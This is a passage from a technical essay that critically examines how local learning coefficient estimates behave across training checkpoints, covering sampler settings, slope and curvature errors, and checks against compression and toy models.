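| Language | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| Language | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |
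| Regression | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Best guess without using the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learning from the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Specialising to typical inputs |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Specialising further |
| Regression | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing identified |

Previous-token heads and induction heads are two parts of one circuit. Previous-token heads let each token carry information about the token before it, and induction heads use that information to continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text.

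The stages mostly recurred when Hoogland and colleagues trained each model five times with different initial weights and batch orders. The language model went through the first four stages every time, but its last stage split into two stages in three of the five runs. The regression model showed the same five stages in every run.

The curves are smooth partly because the sampler used the same random noise and the same sequence of batches at every checkpoint, which doesn't change their overall shape. For the regression model, repeating an estimate with different random seeds gave an average standard deviation of 4.2, which is more than the estimate changed over the whole last stage.

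Hoogland and colleagues also tuned the sampler to give stable estimates. They advise making the localisation strength γ as small as possible without letting chains escape to lower loss, and they treat negative estimates as a problem to fix by tuning. This is part of the reason they report no negative values. For the language model they set nβ to 21.7, based on the batch size of 100. The usual rule would make nβ thousands of times larger, which would also make the error from unfinished training much larger.

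### The comparison with the Hessian

For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues also tracked two measures of curvature, the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue, which revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. Early in the second stage, both the curvature and the estimated LLC rose, but from about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC kept rising. They fell together in the third stage until the curvature began rising around step 120,000. Hoogland and colleagues explain that the largest eigenvalues dominate both Hessian measures, so smaller changes in degeneracy do not show up.

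The comparison favours the LLC, however, because the boundaries are plateaus of the LLC curve. The loss curve clearly showed two of the four boundaries, so the Hessian statistics did worse than the loss on this test too. A neutral test would use boundaries defined by changes in behaviour and compare how well each measure finds them.

The choice of Hessian statistics also matters. At a minimum of a quadratic loss, the localised estimate is the sum of ½h/(h + ρ) over all directions, where h is the curvature in each direction and ρ = γ/(nβ). This sum can be approximated from a Hessian spectrum and, unlike the trace, counts every direction with curvature far above ρ equally. If the sum showed the same stages as the sampler's estimate, the sampler would add little to ordinary curvature. A difference between them would be evidence that the sampler's estimate picks up higher-order degeneracy, as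 it is designed to.

### An effective data distribution

Hoogland and colleagues call it "a priori quite surprising" that the estimator works far from a minimum, and they leave the explanation as an open problem. They suggest that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of some other function that has a stationary point at the current weights.

In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) propose a candidate for this function. They put the probability of each continuation after each context into a matrix, then use singular value decomposition to split it into patterns they call modes. In text from the Pile, one of the strongest patterns links "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the next token "to", and another supplies closing brackets. Rarer patterns have smaller singular values. For example, if two tokens never occur apart, the singular value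 is the square root of the pair's probability.

Removing the weak patterns from the real data distribution leaves an effective distribution. A half-trained model may have learned all the strong patterns and have almost no gradient towards the weak ones. Its weights could then be near a minimum of the loss on the effective distribution, even though the loss on the real distribution is still falling.

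Chen and Murfet prove that the estimator gives nearly the same result for both distributions if two conditions hold everywhere the sampler goes:

- Replacing the real distribution with the effective one changes the gradient of the loss by less than a small amount A.
- The same replacement changes the loss itself by less than a small amount B.

The proof follows two SGLD chains that start at the same checkpoint and receive the same noise, with one distribution each. The difference in gradients pushes the chains apart, and curvature can widen a gap that already exists. The pull towards the checkpoint narrows it. If M is an upper limit on the size of the curvature, the pull is certain to win when γ is greater than nβM. With a constant step size and some small terms left out, the two estimates then differ by at most

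nβQA/(γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB,

where Q is an upper limit on the gradient norm.

Chen and Murfet check these requirements against the settings used for Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights: nβ = 10, γ = 300 and 100 steps per chain. With these settings, the curvature must stay below 30. They found no published spectra for large transformers. The nearest figure they give is a largest eigenvalue of 150, for a trained ResNet with only 270,000 weights. They suggest roughly halving nβ and doubling γ, which would raise the limit to 120, but they say the requirement would be unrealistic if large models had curvatures orders of magnitude higher.

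The requirement may be stricter than necessary. Strong positive curvature draws two nearby chains together if the steps are small enough, but the proof treats all curvature as if it could drive them apart. For a nearly quadratic loss, requiring every eigenvalue to be at least −30 should be enough.

The bound can also be large. With Q = 10, which Chen and Murfet consider reasonable for large language models, and M = 15, it is 6.7A + 20B. This is below 1 if, for example, A is below 0.075 and B is below 0.025. Chen and Murfet argue that both kinds of insensitivity are plausible, but they do not measure A or B in a trained network.

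They also say they have not completely resolved the puzzle. The theorem shows that the estimator cannot distinguish the real loss from the effective loss, but it does not show that the checkpoint is a minimum of either. They think it is more reasonable to expect a minimum of the effective loss than of the real one.

If the checkpoint is exactly stationary for the effective distribution, its whole gradient g on the real data must come from the weak patterns, so A is at least ‖g‖. Since the limit Q must also be at least ‖g‖, the first term of the bound is at least (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. This is also the largest error that a slope can cause in a simple quadratic model with a pull, whatever patterns the network has learned. The theorem can therefore guarantee a small difference only when the pull would keep the slope's effect small anyway.

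### The pull as a plainer explanation

By the error formula from the previous section, the slope lowers the estimate by at most (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ if no direction has negative curvature. At the Pythia-6.9B settings, this bound is 0.3 for a gradient norm of 1 and 33 for a gradient norm of 10. The OPEN-1B run had a median gradient norm of 0.128 after warmup, which would give a bound of about 0.005 at the same settings. Strong localisation, rather than patterns in the data, could therefore explain why the estimates are stable.

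Negative curvature weakens this protection. In a direction with curvature −15, the error is three times as large. At −30 or below, the formula no longer applies because the pull cannot hold the samples in place.

Settings vary widely between studies. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated LLCs for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, using nβ = 30 and γ = 300. The table compares these settings by the curvature at which a direction contributes ¼, half its full value, and the largest error at a gradient norm of 1.

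| Model | nβ | γ | Curvature that counts half | Largest slope error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, Hoogland and colleagues | 21.7 | 100 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Regression model, Hoogland and colleagues | 66.7 | 13.3 | 0.2 | 330 |
| Pythia-6.9B, Chen and Murfet | 10 | 300 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Pythia models, Urdshals and colleagues | 30 | 300 | 10 | 3 |

(The sampler update that Hoogland and colleagues print applies only half of the stated γ. If their code does the same, the errors in the first two rows double.)

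The pull alone can't explain why the regression model's estimates were stable, since a gradient norm of 1 could lower them by 330. Either the model's gradients were small or they pointed in directions of high curvature, where a gradient lowers the estimate less. At a curvature of 10, a gradient norm of 1 lowers the estimate by about 3.

The language model's learning-coefficient estimates are less sensitive to the slope of the loss, but some changes in them are small enough for the slope to matter. The estimate fell by 1.57 in the third stage, and a rise in the gradient norm from 0.5 to 0.76 could cause that fall by itself if the gradient lay in flat directions.

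The pull that provides this protection also suppresses the quantity being measured, most strongly in directions with low curvature. At the Pythia-6.9B settings in the third row, a direction with a curvature of 300 contributes 91% of its full value, one with a curvature of 30 contributes half, and one with a curvature of 1 contributes 3%.

This may help explain why Urdshals and colleagues obtained estimates only in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of weights, values they call unrealistic. A direction whose curvature h is far below ρ adds only about h/(2ρ) to the estimate. With ρ = 10, an estimate of 300 could come from 600 very steep directions, or from billions of nearly flat ones whose curvatures add up to 6,000. The estimate is the same in both cases, although the true learning coefficients could differ by a factor of millions.

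Chen and Murfet describe the inverse temperature as a dial that controls how fine a pattern can affect the estimate. Similarly, in the quadratic approximation, raising nβ at fixed γ lowers ρ, so directions with less curvature begin to contribute to the estimate, but it also increases the slope error.

### Whether short chains reach equilibrium

All these error figures assume that the sampler has reached equilibrium, and a chain of 100 steps may stop well before that. In a flat direction, the variance of the samples reaches a fraction 1 − exp(−ηγk) of its final value after k steps of size η. Their average position, which drifts downhill, reaches a fraction 1 − exp(−ηγk/2) of its final displacement. Chen and Murfet mention two step sizes for Pythia-6.9B, and the results are very different:

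| Step size | Variance after 100 steps | Downhill drift after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 95% | 78% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 26% | 14% |

The estimator averages the loss over the whole chain, including the early steps, which lowers these fractions further. At the smaller step size, the average drift is only 7% of its final value, so the estimate looks stable partly because the chain has had little time to move downhill. The curvature part of the estimate also shrinks, to about 14% of its equilibrium value in flat directions but only to about 70% where the curvature is 300. A short chain therefore weights the estimate even more towards steep directions.

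Hoogland and colleagues used a larger step size, 0.001, and 200 steps for their language model. By the same calculation, the average drift was 90% of its final value, so a short chain does not explain the stability there. The chains settled much more easily than if they had needed to explore a whole basin, because the strong pull confined them to a small region. Their standard deviation was at most about 0.1 per weight in any direction where the loss does not curve downwards.

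The calculation does not apply directly to the results of Urdshals and colleagues, because their sampler adapts the step size to each weight. They acknowledge that existing convergence proofs require conditions, such as long chains and shrinking steps, that do not all hold in practice.

### Sampling at right angles to the gradient

Another way to remove the slope is to confine the sampling chain to the hyperplane perpendicular to the gradient at the checkpoint, as some of the 2023 experiments on modular addition did.

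On a quadratic loss, the correction works very well. In the two-weight example at (0.1, 1), with nβ = 100 and no pull, the true value is 1 and the ordinary estimate is −6. The restriction leaves one direction, which has positive curvature and no slope, so the estimate becomes ½. The remaining error of ½ is the contribution of the excluded direction, which would hardly matter in a network with thousands of weights.

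Restricting the chain to the hyperplane works less well in real networks. If the loss curves downwards within the hyperplane, the chain can still escape to lower values. The direction of a gradient estimated from a small batch is also slightly wrong, so part of the slope remains within the hyperplane. The hyperplane also depends on the choice of coordinates.

The experimenters estimated the LLC at evenly spaced checkpoints of a small network learning addition modulo 53. The estimates closely followed the network's performance on held-out data, even though the sampler used only training data. They also reflected the network's change from memorising the training examples to using a general method, which happened after the training loss had levelled off. The experimenters repeated the measurement on a second network.

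The result is encouraging, but the experiment had no controls to show that the restriction caused it. The experimenters adjusted the temperature at the same time, and although they thought the restriction made the results more robust, they showed no matching curve without it. It would help to run an unrestricted chain with the same settings and a chain restricted to a random hyperplane. These two should behave almost identically. If the gradient matters, the chain restricted to the hyperplane perpendicular to it should differ from both.

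### When a falling loss could produce the curve

If the pull toward the checkpoint is weak, the learning-coefficient estimate is too low by nβ times the excess loss. The estimate therefore rises whenever the loss falls, even if the shape of the basin stays the same, and this can look like growing complexity.

The effect could be large. After its first stage, the language model's loss fell by another 2.14. Multiplying this by the nβ of 21.7 gives 46, which is more than the estimate's rise of 31 over the same period. The pull should have prevented most of this error, but the rise is not good evidence of growing complexity until someone checks how much of the error remained.

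The stages where the estimate fell are more informative, because a falling loss cannot lower the estimate in this way. In the regression model's third and fourth stages, the estimate dropped by 56 while the loss fell slightly. For a quadratic loss, slope errors cannot exceed nβ times the excess loss, so an error of 56 would need an excess loss of about 0.85. The final 180,000 steps of training lowered the loss by only 0.03. An increase in the slope error is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, which probably reflects a real change in the local shape of the loss.

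Hoogland and colleagues found that many weights in the network's normalisation layers went to zero during these stages, which made the output insensitive to many other weights. They conjecture that this accounts for part of the drop in the estimate. This is plausible, but testing it would require intervening on the weights, for example by keeping the normalisation weights from reaching zero and seeing whether the estimate still falls.

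The same problem of a falling loss arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bayesian theory to this setting. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible expected reward and what the agent's policy earns in expectation. The extended theory predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

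The test agent looked for cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the training episodes, and in the other episodes it was equally likely to be anywhere in the grid. The agent first learned to move up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. At each transition, the regret fell sharply and the estimated LLC rose sharply.

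The policies clearly become more complex, which supports the theory's account. But a sudden drop in regret would also produce a sudden rise in the estimate if the earlier policy was not at a minimum, so the estimate rising in steps as regret falls in steps is not enough to confirm that account. A stronger test would vary γ and nβ at the checkpoints on either side of a transition. The slope error and the curvature part respond differently to these settings, so the test could show which of them jumps.

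Measuring only at the end of training reduces the problem. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on regression problems drawn from a fixed set of hidden rules. With about 16 to 128 rules, the networks first approached ridge regression, a general method, and later specialised to the rules in the training set. With at least 362 rules, they stayed with the general method.

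Carroll and colleagues explained this as a shift from a simple solution to a more accurate but more complex one. They checked the explanation by comparing fully trained networks. As they had predicted, the estimated LLC of the specialised solution rose with M and passed that of the general solution at about the point where the temporary use of ridge regression began. It levelled off above M = 32, which they had not expected. This is evidence that the estimates can rank different solutions, but it does not validate the estimates at the checkpoints in between.

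### Compression as an independent check

Urdshals and colleagues tested the estimates against something one can measure without a sampler. If many nearby weight settings work equally well, one should be able to store the weights with less precision. For a minimum with learning coefficient λ in a network with d weights, they argue that the number of bits needed per weight is about

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε),

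where ε is the acceptable rise in loss.

In one experiment, the weights of Pythia checkpoints were rounded to a limited set of evenly spaced values. Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed more values to keep the rise in loss to 0.5. Within selected ranges of checkpoints, straight lines fitted this relationship with an R² of at least 0.98.

The correlation between the LLC and the required number of values is not conclusive evidence of a link, because both generally rise during training and would correlate with almost anything else that rises steadily. When Urdshals and colleagues plotted the required number of values against the training step instead of the LLC, the curves looked similar, as they had expected. They also chose which checkpoints to include in the fits. A more demanding test would be to compare models at the same training step, or to check whether the LLC predicts compressibility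 after accounting for the step.

The size of the effect does not match the formula either. For a learning-coefficient estimate of 500, ε = 0.5 and 6.9 billion weights, the formula gives about 7 × 10⁻⁸ bits per weight, but even a choice between two values takes one bit. The formula leaves out terms that could matter at such a large ε, and the estimates are probably far too low. The experiment therefore supports only the ordering of the checkpoints.

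The relationship between compressibility and the LLC estimate was weaker for other forms of compression. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with low-rank approximations, the largest model's compressibility levelled off late in training while its LLC estimate kept rising. When they added random noise of the same size to every weight, the relationship was complicated, perhaps because the weights changed in size. The noise result matters because a strongly localised LLC estimate also measures how much the loss rises under noise.

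### A toy model where the curve misleads

Experiments from 2026 on a toy network gave less favorable results. The network compresses several features into two dimensions, and under some conditions the effective rank of its weight matrix jumps from about 1.81 to 2. Researchers can therefore check whether the estimated LLC responds at the right time.

The learning-coefficient estimate responds to the late jump in rank when that jump is clean. It was consistently higher at the middle of the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. But only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings showed a clean jump. The estimate also did not respond when the features themselves appeared, much earlier, at around step 700.

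The most damaging result came from changing how sparse the features were. In one setting, the network represents exactly two features and no jump occurs, yet the estimate drifted about three times as much as in the setting with jumps. The two drifts are not strictly comparable, because changing the sparsity also changes the loss. Even so, a large movement in the curve is not reliable evidence that a circuit has formed. The transformers' stages were repeatable across five runs, but only the separate measurements of behaviour and attention heads connect those stages to circuits.

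### What a checkpoint series can show

Researchers can use a series of estimates made at fixed sampler settings to track relative change and decide where to look for a change in the network. Urdshals and colleagues interpret their series this way, assuming that the settings distort the estimates similarly at every checkpoint.

That assumption can fail even if the settings never change. If the weights before a normalisation layer double in size while the network's predictions stay the same, their curvature falls to a quarter of its previous value. With ρ = 30, a direction whose curvature drops from 30 to 7.5 then contributes 0.1 to the estimate instead of 0.25. The estimate falls although the function and its true complexity are unchanged. Reporting the weight norm and the full gradient norm beside each estimate would help identify such cases, as would repeating the series with a different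 γ.

The training loss has no true LLC at a checkpoint where its gradient is non-zero, so no choice of γ, nβ or chain length can make the series measure one. Using the behavioural loss instead would give each estimate a true value to approach, because every checkpoint is a minimum of that loss. But the estimates would then describe how many weight changes preserve the network's current behaviour, including its mistakes.
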